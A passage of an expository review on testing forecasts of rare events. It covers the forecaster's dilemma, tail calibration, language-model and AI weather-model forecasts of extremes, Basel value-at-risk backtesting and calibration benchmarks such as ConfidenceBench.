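Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a part that an expert can know in advance and a larger part that is pure chance. The "perfect" forecaster knows the first part and describes the chance correctly. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the overall distribution and states it every time. The "extremist" knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast. Lower scores are better:

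| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% only | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores by far the worst over all outcomes but the best on the highest 5%, because extreme outcomes are partly bad luck that nobody could have forecast. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast is centred on 0.67 on average and the extremist's on 3.17, which is closer. The effect disappears if the expert can know most of the outcome in advance, but bank failures and pandemics are not that predictable.

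The same reversal occurs in real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared models of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. A model that let its coefficients and the size of economic shocks change over time had a better (lower) CRPS than a simpler model with fixed values (0.292 against 0.330). In the 10% of quarters with the weakest growth, the simpler model scored slightly better, and clearly better when forecasting four quarters ahead (0.870 against 0.970). When they looked only at the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed to forecast better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

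The bias also gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that if evaluation starts only after a disaster, nobody checks false alarms, while a correct alarm greatly benefits the forecaster. Lerch and colleagues cite a study of the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists in which the economists who did best on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall.

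Testers can avoid the dilemma by grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome. They can safely look only at events that a model put below 1%, because the model's forecasts fixed that group before anyone knew the outcomes. For forecasts of quantities, they can use the threshold-weighted CRPS, which counts every occasion but adds up the Brier score only over thresholds above a chosen level. In the table, this score again ranks the extremist last, but it barely separates the other two because they differ little in the far tail.

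Weighted scores can favour forecasters who understate the risk of extreme outcomes. If no outcome has passed the threshold yet, the score depends only on how much probability each forecaster put above it, and the one who put the least there wins. Lerch and colleagues simulated this with samples of 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution, comparing a forecast whose tail was somewhat too light with one whose tail was much too light. As they raised the threshold, which concentrated the score further on the tail, the tests stopped favouring the better forecast and increasingly favoured the worse one.

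They also found that weighting generally added little statistical power. If one of two forecasters is exactly right, the most powerful test is the likelihood ratio over all outcomes, by a theorem Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933. The ordinary logarithmic score comes close to that test and uses common outcomes as well as rare ones.

### Tail calibration

Scores compare forecasters with each other. To test whether a forecast's tail is right, Allen and colleagues propose a direct check called tail calibration. It starts from a high threshold, such as 20 mm of rain in a day. The chance of exceeding 30 mm equals the chance of exceeding 20 mm multiplied by the chance of exceeding 30 mm once 20 mm has been exceeded. A forecaster can get either factor wrong, so the tester checks them separately.

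The occurrence ratio measures the first factor. It is the number of days on which rainfall passed the threshold, divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities that it would. A ratio of 2 means such days were twice as common as forecast.

The severity condition covers the second factor, using only the days that passed the threshold. Let F(y) be the forecast probability of at most y, and let t be the threshold. For each of these days the tester calculates

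z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

which is the position of the actual amount within the part of the forecast that lies above the threshold. Suppose the forecast gave a 2% chance of more than 20 mm and a 0.5% chance of more than 30 mm, and 30 mm fell. Then z is (0.995 − 0.98)/0.02, or 0.75. If the forecasts are right, the values of z spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 1 mean that heavy rain, when it comes, is heavier than forecast.

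A forecaster can pass the first check and fail the second, as in this simplified version of an example by Allen and colleagues. Half of all days are stormy and half are calm. Rainfall follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 mm on stormy days and 2 mm on calm days. A forecaster who cannot tell which kind of day is coming tosses a coin to choose between the stormy-day and calm-day forecasts. Rainfall passes 20 mm on 6.8% of days, and the forecast probabilities also average 6.8%, so the occurrence ratio is 1. But nearly all the days above 20 mm are stormy, and half of them received the calm-day forecast, which gives almost no probability to amounts far above 20 mm. As a result, about 37% of the z values lie above 0.9, when only 10% should.

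The opposite failure occurs when a forecaster knows the true distribution but halves every probability above 20 mm. The forecast has the right shape beyond the threshold and passes the severity check, but its occurrence ratio is 2.

Standard calibration tests can miss both failures, because common outcomes dominate them too. Allen and colleagues found a real case in 81,548 next-day rain forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe from 2017 and 2018. They statistically corrected output from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts in two ways, one assuming a logistic distribution and the other a generalized extreme value distribution, which allows a heavier tail. Choosing by CRPS would have favored the logistic forecasts, which scored about 1% better even though their tails were far too light. At thresholds of 10 and 15 mm, the logistic forecasts failed both checks with p-values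 of practically zero. The extreme value forecasts did much better but not perfectly, with p-values at 15 mm of 0.83 for severity and 0.04 for occurrence.

The check needs many extreme outcomes. Rainfall exceeds 15 mm on about one day in 200 at these stations, so the two years should include roughly 400 cases across all stations. A single station would provide about four, which is too few to judge severity. Neighbouring stations also record the same storms, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-values suggest. A lower threshold gives more cases but makes the test less informative about the extremes.

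Using a more flexible model does not by itself fix miscalibration in the tail. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) found that forecasts of UK wind speeds from simple statistical formulas, neural networks and generative models all had miscalibrated tails. Training a model specifically for tail calibration helped, but it worsened the model's forecasts of common outcomes.

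When a language model gives only the probability of a yes-or-no event, there is no severity to check. The occurrence ratio still applies, and it needs as many outcomes as the counts in the previous section.

### Where more capable models score worse

The choice of score can determine whether more capable models appear to forecast better or worse. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, studied 29 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked them by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each quantity, the models gave the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. The results below are rank correlations between capability and forecasting performance. A value of +1 would mean that performance always improved with capability, and −1 that it always got worse.

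The first questions came from simulated game worlds, which *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes in detail. Computer players play Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. The benchmark freezes each game at turn 60 and converts its state into a report of about 300 lines, with tables, histories and a list of events. A model reads the report and forecasts, for example, how much gold a civilisation will have at turns 90, 120 and so on up to 270. The game then continues and supplies the answers, so nobody has to wait for real events and no model can have seen the outcomes in training.

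The games are hard to forecast. Ten people tried 24 of the questions, and even their averaged answers did no better than a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the possible ranges. Nine selected models made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself, so misreading the reports was not the models' main problem. But by the last two horizons, about half of the treasury outcomes fell below the models' 10th percentile, when only a tenth should have.

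At turn 90, more capable models had better CRPS, with a correlation of +0.67. By turn 270 they had worse CRPS, with a correlation of −0.42. On yes-or-no questions about the same worlds, such as whether a treasury would be larger than at turn 60, more capable models had better Brier scores, with a correlation of +0.45. Merrill and colleagues also calculated Brier scores from the percentile forecasts themselves and found a correlation of +0.50, so the different question formats do not explain the contrast.

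Scoring individual percentiles with the pinball loss showed that the fault was in the 90th. For that percentile, the loss adds 0.9 for each unit the outcome is above the forecast and 0.1 for each unit it is below. For quantities that can fall, such as gold, territory and population, the correlation for this percentile went from +0.78 at turn 90 to −0.57 at turn 270, while the correlation for the 10th percentile hardly changed. More capable models recognised growth and extended it further upwards, so their 90th percentiles were far too high when the growth ended.

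At turn 270, an average of only 61% of outcomes fell below the models' 90th percentiles, so the models usually set this percentile too low, not too high. The more capable models came closer to the correct 90%. By the usual definition, they were still poorly calibrated at this percentile but better than the less capable models, even though their pinball loss was worse.

The two findings are compatible because the loss has no upper limit. If the outcome is 100, a 90th-percentile forecast of 50 gives a loss of 45, while a forecast of one million gives a loss of about 100,000. A single wild overshoot can therefore outweigh two thousand forecasts that were too low. The Brier score for one threshold cannot exceed 1, so it penalizes a wild overshoot hardly more than a modest one. Testers assessing calibration should check how many outcomes fall below each forecast percentile, as well as the CRPS.

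### Epidemics, house prices and inflation

To find out what causes the reversal, Merrill and colleagues generated 50 artificial epidemics. The models saw 60 days of accelerating growth as a bare list of numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. Between day 70 and day 149, a simulated public-health measure cut transmission by 30% to 70%. More capable models again did worse. They did better in a control with linear growth and a sudden drop. An appendix contradicts the main text by describing the control's correlation as null, but neither version shows more capable models doing worse. A sudden drop alone is therefore not enough to produce the effect. The study did not test accelerating growth that continued, so it does not show whether a break in the growth is necessary.

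The real data gave similar results, at least when the models received only numbers:

| Series | Correlation of capability with CRPS performance | Change when the prompt names the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial epidemics | −0.62 | +0.24 |
| Straight-line control | +0.61 | not tested |
| COVID-19 cases, 60 countries | −0.54 | +0.88 |
| House prices, 19 US cities, 36 months ahead | −0.67 | +0.86 |
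| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 | 0.00 |
| Measles, 1,339 state-seasons, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 | +0.36 |
| Recent US influenza, 50 series | +0.14 | not tested |

The measles series are the most informative because they cover every US state and season from 1928 to 1962 with enough data, whether the outbreak was mild or severe. For COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, the researchers chose episodes in which they already knew the trend had broken. This creates a version of the forecaster's dilemma, because a model that extrapolates growth will score badly on a collection of trends that ended. On measles, more capable models did better two weeks ahead (a correlation of +0.64), but the correlation crossed zero at around eight weeks.

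Even here, a few huge errors strongly influenced the result. At 16 weeks, three of the models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, while the Mistral models, which rank fairly low in capability, averaged about 400. Without the Mistral models, the correlation shrinks to −0.20 and loses statistical significance. Merrill and colleagues attribute the result to routine seasons in which outcomes stayed near the median and far below the raised 90th percentile. But on average only 10% of outcomes fell below the models' median forecasts and only 21% below their 90th percentiles, so a minority of enormous overshoots seems a better explanation.

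The measles data also show that a benchmark can easily miss such errors. The researchers calculated Brier scores at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes, and more capable models scored better at every one. They recommend that benchmarks use the CRPS, the logarithmic score or Brier scores at several upper-tail thresholds. Based on their figures, Brier scores would have revealed the problem only at thresholds above the 90th percentile.

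A further experiment separated the effects of model size and later training by testing Meta's Llama 3.1 at 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. On the artificial epidemics, this training made the CRPS at least ten times worse for 41% of series in the smaller model and 63% in the larger one. In a control with straight-line growth and no crash, it never did so at the same horizon. The larger assistant's average CRPS was about 4 × 10^16 infections, even after trimming the most extreme series, although the populations were at most a million. The models' input did not identify the numbers as epidemic data.

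Naming the subject helped in most cases. For COVID-19, adding the country and starting date to the prompt changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. Part of that improvement may come from the models' training data, which included accounts of how the pandemic went. For measles, saying only that the numbers described a communicable disease changed the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. People who ask a model for a forecast normally say what it is about, so the results from prompts that contained only numbers probably overstate the problem in everyday use.

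Hyperinflation is the exception. When asked directly what was happening in these economies, four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases, but naming the subject did not improve the correlation. In one forecast for Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could stabilise prices, but still followed the trend and gave median forecasts about seven million times too high.

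The influenza result suggests that the effect depends on how sharply a series rises and falls. Even the most explosive historical flu epidemics in the study had a median overshoot of only about three times, much less than in the worst measles outbreaks. More capable models did not do worse on the flu epidemics.

The 2,310 questions about quantities in the game worlds come from only 11 games, and one war can decide many outcomes in the same game, so the evidence is weaker than the number of questions suggests. The 95% interval for the correlation at turn 270 runs from −0.72 to −0.02, but it reflects only the choice of models and would be wider if it also allowed for the choice of games.

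Models stronger than Claude Opus 4.6 have since appeared, and these results cannot show whether they make the same mistake. Most runs outside the game worlds also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, but more reasoning did not obviously help. Among the 11 models that reasoned by default in the game worlds, the correlation at turn 270 was −0.56, although with so few models this could be chance.

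The events in the study were also not especially rare. Treasuries lost more than 40% from their peak in 91% of the game worlds, and the models never gave a percentile above the 90th. The study shows that a model can improve on yes-or-no questions while its errors about large quantities grow. However, testing one-in-a-hundred or one-in-a-thousand forecasts would require percentiles much further into the tail and far more independent outcomes.

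## How weather services and banks check forecasts against observations

Weather services come closest to having enough outcomes to test small probabilities. They forecast the same quantities for thousands of places every day, and instruments record the outcomes within hours. Banks test one of their risk forecasts every trading day, which yields only about 250 outcomes a year, so a serious error can pass their test for years.

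### A day at ECMWF

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) starts a new global forecast four times a day. The two main forecasts start from the state of the atmosphere at midnight and noon UTC and extend 15 days ahead. Each is an ensemble, meaning ECMWF runs its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), about 50 times from slightly different starting conditions. If London exceeds 35 °C on Tuesday afternoon in 5 of 50 runs, the forecast probability is 10%.

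The starting conditions come from tens of millions of observations a day by satellites, aircraft, balloons, ships and ground stations. ECMWF combines them with a recent short forecast to produce the analysis, its best estimate of the weather at every point on a global grid. Software also uses the analysis to check earlier forecasts, pairing each value with what earlier runs forecast for that place and hour. Two main runs a day each reach 15 days ahead, so a single noon temperature in London can be compared with 30 forecasts, made between 12 hours and 15 days earlier. Meteorologists call the forecast horizon the lead time, and they score each lead time separately.

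Because the analysis partly reflects ECMWF's own model, researchers also compare forecasts with weather station measurements. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) used 5,778 stations and paired each with the nearest land point on the forecast grid, if one lay within 30 km. One forecast a day for that many stations gives about 2.1 million forecast-outcome pairs a year at each lead time.

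Weather services get results quickly. ECMWF continually monitors the accuracy of its forecasts and publishes the statistics, according to its *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. It also presents a summary to a committee of its member states once a year. National services run their own checks. MET Norway (2026) verifies the control run, one of the 30 members of a regional ensemble. The ensemble forecasts up to 66 hours ahead, so the outcome of even the longest forecast is known in less than three days.

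This loop can expose some errors within days. Suppose a model gives every station a 1% chance of an unusually hot day tomorrow, and the true chance is 5%. By the earlier calculation, exposing the error at odds of 20 to 1 takes 73 independent forecasts on average. If the average correlation between stations is 0.01, the 5,778 stations are equivalent to about 98 independent ones, so one day of outcomes could be enough. If the model instead gives a 0.1% chance and the true chance is 0.5%, the test needs 740 independent forecasts, or about eight days. In practice it would take somewhat longer, because weather is similar from one day to the next.

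### Reforecasts and pooling

Model upgrades interrupt the record of forecast results. ECMWF introduced one version of its model on 12 November 2024 and the next on 12 May 2026 (MET Norway, 2026), so the first collected only 18 months of live results. Results from earlier versions are an imperfect guide to a new one. The November 2024 upgrade, for example, improved medium-range scores outside the tropics by several per cent, according to Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025*.

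ECMWF fills the gap with reforecasts, which are runs of the new model on past dates. For a given calendar date, it typically starts the model from the same date in each of the past 20 years, with 11 ensemble members each time. The outcomes are already known, so the forecasts can be checked immediately. The 220 runs provide only 20 outcomes per place, because all the members for one year share the same outcome, but 5,778 stations together provide about 116,000 outcomes for one calendar date. Meteorologists can use them to find, for example, that the model is usually too warm in a certain valley or that it produces 35 °C in London less often than it occurs. Reforecasts for early years may look worse than current forecasts because fewer satellites observed the starting conditions.

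Pooling forecasts across places provides even more rare cases. A temperature of 35 °C is common in Seville but very rare in Oslo, so meteorologists set a separate threshold for each place. Wessel and colleagues calculated thresholds for each grid point, month and hour of the day from the years 1979 to 2017. A value above the 99th percentile counts as hot for that place and season, and a value above everything in those years counts as a record. One forecast a day at each of the 351,848 grid points on land provides 128 million outcomes a year at each lead time. If 1% of them exceed the 99th percentile, there are 1.3 million cases.

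### The event expected once in a century

Even reforecasts provide too few cases of an event expected once in 100 years at a site. Twenty years of reforecasts have an 82% chance of containing no such event at that site, and the 39 years from 1979 to 2017 have a 68% chance. For an event expected once in 50 years, the chance over those 39 years is still 45%.

Across 5,778 stations, about 58 once-in-a-century cases should occur every year, but many of them will belong to the same storm or heatwave. At noon UTC on 19 July 2022, London, Paris and Brussels all exceeded their records for that month and hour. These would count as three cases in a table of results, but a tester would learn little more from them than from one. If such an event affects 30 stations on average, the 58 cases come from about two separate events. A tester needs three or four separate events to detect a model that underestimates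 their probability by a factor of five, which means about two years of worldwide data. For a single country, it could take many decades.

The measurements are uncertain too. Researchers commonly use either ECMWF's operational analysis or ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF produced with one fixed version of its model. Wessel and colleagues counted 795,818 heat records in the operational analysis for 2022 and 622,799 in ERA5, but only 317,268 appeared in both, so a warning that is correct according to one dataset can be a false alarm according to the other. The disagreement was much smaller for moderately hot weather, and greatest over mountains and coasts, where the finer grid of the operational analysis makes a difference.

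The climate also changes while testers collect outcomes. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports 162,751 heat records and 32,991 cold records on land in 2020, relative to the years 1979 to 2017. In a stable climate the two numbers would be about equal. A temperature that used to occur once in a century can now be much more common, and reforecasts from 20 years ago test the model in a cooler climate than today's. Waiting longer for more outcomes does not solve this, because the probability being tested keeps changing.

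### AI weather models and broken records

AI weather models learn from past data, usually ERA5, to predict how the atmosphere will change over the next few hours, and they repeat that step to produce a long forecast. They run in minutes and often beat physics-based models on average scores. ECMWF now runs AI models alongside the IFS. The AI models forecast the same quantities, so their forecasts go through the same daily check, and researchers have also tested them on hundreds of thousands of record-breaking events. Results differ on whether AI models forecast these events better or worse than physics-based models.

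Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution run of its physics-based model. Each AI model gives a single forecast without probabilities. The tests covered 2018 and 2020, both after the end of the training data. Across all weather in 2020, the AI models generally had smaller errors than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at nearly all lead times. The further a temperature exceeded the old heat record, the more the AI models underestimated it, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit. The AI models also tended to make errors on the same events, so agreement among them would have been poor evidence that a forecast was right.

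Wessel and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about heat. They compared ECMWF's 50-member ensemble with two AI ensembles from Google, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, using forecasts for 2022 up to five days ahead. For forecasts of whether a heat record would occur three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the ECMWF ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. They also checked tail calibration, which measures whether the models forecast both the frequency and the size of extremes correctly. Records were 1.48 times as common as the ECMWF ensemble implied, and between 0.94 and 0.97 times as common as the two AI ensembles implied.

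They also corrected the ECMWF ensemble statistically, using its errors from 2018 and 2019, which came mostly from ordinary weather. The correction improved the ensemble's scores but replaced one tail error with another. The corrected forecasts overstated the risk of records, which occurred only 0.72 times as often as forecast.

The two studies tested different kinds of forecast. Developers train single-forecast AI models to minimise the squared error, and the best way to do that is to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 34 °C or 40 °C and the record is 38 °C, such a model would forecast 37 °C and miss any chance of a record. A single physics-based run would show either 34 °C or 40 °C, so it would forecast a record half the time. An ensemble avoids this problem because it can give the record a 50% chance.

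*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the consequences for 2022, using 708 starting times and lead times of up to ten days. Zhang is also the lead author of the study that favoured HRES. In the table, "missed" is the share of observed records that the model did not forecast, and "false" is the share of its forecast records that did not occur.

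| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: false | Cold: missed | Cold: false | Wind: missed | Wind: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 49% | 46% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 50% | 70% | 37% | 91% | 68% |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% | 50% | 94% | 43% | 96% | 76% |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% | 29% | 65% | 22% | 90% | 36% |

HRES missed the fewest records, but about two-thirds of its forecast heat records were false alarms. A score calculated only on observed records ignores those false alarms, which is the forecaster's dilemma again, and that score ranked HRES best. When Biegert and colleagues used a score that covers all days but gives extra weight to extremes, HRES did worst at longer lead times. That score is also biased, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss. After they corrected each model's calibration errors, the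 models' scores differed much less. The models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about coming records, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less, and the models differed mainly in how often they forecast a record.

HRES also did better when Zhang and colleagues grouped cases by whether the forecast itself exceeded the record. This grouping avoids the forecaster's dilemma, so the dilemma does not fully explain HRES's advantage. The result seems to hold for the single-forecast models they tested, but it provides little evidence about AI ensembles, which give the probabilities that matter for calibration.

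The results for physics-based forecasts also conflict. In 2022, HRES forecast heat records about 1.5 times as often as they occurred, while ECMWF's ensemble, built on the same physics, forecast them too rarely. The two studies defined records somewhat differently and covered different lead times, and the ensemble had a coarser grid than HRES at the time. Neither study establishes which difference matters most.

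The choice of reference data can reverse the result for AI ensembles. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 instead of the operational analysis, the ECMWF ensemble had a better Brier score than the AI ensembles for records three days ahead. Against weather station observations, which are a more independent check, WeatherNext 2 was better than the ECMWF ensemble by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen was better by 7% and 16%. The station results are fairly strong evidence for the AI ensembles, although the study covers only temperature in a single year. About half of the station records were still hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the ECMWF ensemble.

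A model can forecast a tropical cyclone's position well but its strength less well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 cyclones with winds of at least 64 knots. For about 90% of the 41 cyclones from 2025 whose positions could be compared, WeatherNext 2 (called FGN in the paper) gave the actual positions a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did. But it tended to underestimate peak winds in the earlier part of the forecasts, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The test included only cyclones that formed, so it cannot show whether the models' probabilities of a cyclone forming were right.

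### Storms stronger than any in training

A record in one place may be normal elsewhere, so forecasting it doesn't prove that a model can handle something entirely new. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested that directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The researchers trained one version of an AI model called FourCastNet without any cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the three strongest classes, and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

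The model failed to forecast Category 5 cyclones. A cyclone's central pressure falls as the storm strengthens, and in these data a Category 5 storm has a pressure below 970 hectopascals (hPa). The training data contained no tropical pressure below 988 hPa, and the forecasts barely went below 980. When the forecast started from a storm already stronger than anything in the training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. A version trained with the same amount of data removed at random did about as well as the version trained on all the data, so having less data did not cause the failure.

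All versions were about equally accurate on global weather, weak cyclones, and the paths of strong cyclones. This is the more worrying result for detecting errors, because a service that monitored only those scores would have had no warning before the first Category 5 storm.

Other versions were trained without the strong storms from just one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They forecast Category 5 storms in that basin much better than the version trained without any strong storms, though usually not as well as the full model. They had apparently learned from strong cyclones elsewhere. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way, probably because different physical processes drive them.

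In October 2026, the University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth announced in *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events* that AI models can forecast such events by learning from other regions. The Chicago study *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines this idea, which it calls translocation, using the Dubai floods of April 2024. In a 100 km square around Dubai, 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours, while the highest value there in the training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model AIFS both forecast more than 50 mm. FuXi forecast the storm but only about 25 mm of rain. Physics-based forecasts were also good. ECMWF reports in its Newsletter 180 that an early version of its AI ensemble matched the average rainfall of its physics-based ensemble from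 12 April onwards, four days before the peak, but forecast less rain before then.

Similar storms had brought as much rain to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. To test whether GraphCast relied on them, Sun and colleagues trained it further on altered data in which such storms outside Dubai never brought more than 30 mm. Its forecast for Dubai then fell to slightly above 30 mm, while its forecasts of winds and pressure patterns stayed good. This shows that data from other regions affected the forecast for Dubai. It is weaker evidence that the model could not have extrapolated from smaller storms, because the altered data trained it to expect no more than 30 mm from storms that had in fact brought more. The cyclone experiment avoids this problem because it removed the strong storms altogether.

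Learning from other regions also has limits. Sun and colleagues looked at the five heaviest rainfalls from storms of this kind between 2020 and 2023, which brought around 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. Although GraphCast's training data included a storm with 126 mm, its five-day forecasts reached only 30 to 60 mm, partly because AI models tend to smooth out small-scale features such as intense rain. A success like Dubai therefore doesn't show that a model's probabilities for the heaviest rain anywhere in the world are right.

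### A bank's 250 days

Banks that trade in financial markets state a loss limit for each day, called the value at risk. A 99% limit of €10 million means the bank expects to lose more than €10 million on only 1% of days. The next day's accounts show whether the loss exceeded the limit, so the forecast horizon is one day.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, introduced a test of these limits in 1996. The bank counts its breaches over the past 250 trading days, about a year. A correct model should produce 2.5 breaches on average. Up to four breaches put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone. Under the original rules, the regulator set the bank's required capital by multiplying its risk figure by 3 in the green zone. The multiplier rose in steps through the yellow zone to 4 in the red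 zone, where the supervisor presumes the model is wrong.

Suppose a model has twice the permitted rate of breaches, so the limit fails on 2% of days. If the days are independent, the probability of at most four breaches is

Σ C(250, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(250 − k), summed over k = 0 to 4,

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The sum is 0.439. A model with twice the permitted breaches thus has a 44% chance of landing in the green zone. The same calculation gives the other figures:

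| True breach rate | Average breaches in 250 days | Green zone | Yellow zone | Red zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct) | 2.5 | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 5 | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19% | 81% |

The test reliably catches a fivefold error within a year but often misses a twofold one. Lowering the boundary would catch more bad models but also penalise more correct ones. If the green zone ended at two breaches, a correct model would leave it 46% of the time.

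Paul Kupiec, an economist, proposed a more formal test in 1995. It compares the likelihood of the observed breaches under the stated rate p with their likelihood under the observed rate. With x breaches in n days, the statistic is

LR = 2 [x ln((x/n)/p) + (n − x) ln((1 − x/n)/(1 − p))].

Analysts reject the model at the 5% level if LR exceeds 3.84. For a 99% limit and 250 days, rejecting a model for understating risk takes seven breaches, which give an LR of 5.50; six give only 3.56. A model with a true breach rate of 2%, twice the intended 1%, has seven or more breaches only 24% of the time. With 1,000 days, the test rejects a model for too many breaches at 17 or more, which happens about 78% of the time when the true rate is 2%. Detecting a twofold error reasonably reliably therefore takes about four years.

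Kupiec's test can also reject a model for overstating risk. A year without any breaches gives an LR of 5.03, above the threshold of 3.84, yet a correct model has an 8% chance of such a year. In total, the test wrongly rejects a correct model about 9.5% of the time over 250 days, almost twice the intended 5%. The threshold comes from a large-sample approximation, which is inaccurate when only 2.5 breaches are expected.

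Later Basel rules also test individual trading desks. A desk fails if it breaches its 99% limit more than 12 times in a year, so a desk that breaches it on 2% of days, twice the permitted rate, would pass 99.8% of the time. Pooling desks or banks gives more data, but market crashes hit most of them on the same days. Breaches also tend to cluster, so the probabilities in the table overstate how much a year of data can show. A model that understates crisis risk may have no more than the usual number of breaches for years and then have ten in a month.

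A count of breaches also doesn't show how large the losses were. With a limit of €10 million, a loss of €11 million counts the same as a loss of €1 billion. A bank checking its estimate of the loss exceeded on one trading day in a thousand would wait four years, on average, for a single breach.

### What makes a loop fast

The two loops differ most in how often the event repeats. An event with a 1% chance at each station each day happens about 58 times a day across 5,778 stations, while a bank with a correct 99% limit averages 2.5 breaches a year. Both institutions get each outcome equally quickly, but the bank needs years to collect enough of them.

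Repeated forecasts help only if their outcomes can be counted together, which requires a fixed target. Weather services can forecast the same quantity every day, such as the noon temperature two metres above the ground. A bank's portfolio changes daily, but the loss should exceed each day's limit with the same 1% probability, so analysts can count all the days together. Questions about world affairs usually differ in wording and subject, and it is often less clear which of them a tester should count together.

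Thermometers and accounting systems also measure the outcome automatically, so nobody has to decide whether the event happened. They record ordinary days as well as extreme ones, while news coverage mostly leaves out the ordinary days.

Finally, analysts can run these models on past data. ECMWF can test a new version on 20 years of weather before anyone relies on it, and a bank can apply today's risk model to the price movements of 2008 and count the breaches within hours. For AI weather models, such tests only work on years outside the training data, and a language model asked to forecast the events of 2008 was probably trained on text about the financial crisis.

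## What held-out tests show about rare cases

A held-out test is the fastest way to check a foundation model's probabilities. It uses questions or data that the model was not trained on and whose answers are already known, so the tester doesn't have to wait for events, and the detection lag can be a few hours. However, such a test measures how well the model's probabilities fit settled facts and past data, and even a large test contains few rare cases.

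### Questions with known answers

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, follow the usual procedure. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each and kept them private. Some questions need arithmetic or spatial reasoning, and some ask for a particular word in a well-known book. Others are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each of 15 models gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and took the whole test three times, which required only about 9,000 requests. The researchers then compared confidence with accuracy in ten bins, as in a reliability diagram.

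A model that guesses at random and always gives 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367, and nearly all its confidence values were either close to 25% or above 80%.

Each question has four options, so a confidence below 25% in the chosen answer makes little sense, and the test checks small probabilities only indirectly. A stated confidence of 99% implies a 1% chance of being wrong. If a model stated 99% on all 200 questions, it should make about two mistakes, and ten would be strong evidence of overconfidence. In practice only some answers get 99%, which leaves fewer to check, and taking the test three times adds no new questions.

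Testing a stated 1% chance of error also requires a very accurate answer key. If 1% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that correctly states a 1% chance of error will appear to be wrong about 2% of the time. For example, *HLE-Verified* (2026) recalculated the accuracy and calibration error of eight frontier models after correcting flawed questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used benchmark of very hard academic questions.

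### Confidence on hard questions

Scale Labs publishes a leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 questions. The leaderboard reports calibration error as the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight than expected calibration error does. When the benchmark first appeared, models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly and had calibration errors above 80 points. In November 2026, the top model had 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39 points, and the second had 46.5% accuracy and an error of 20 points.

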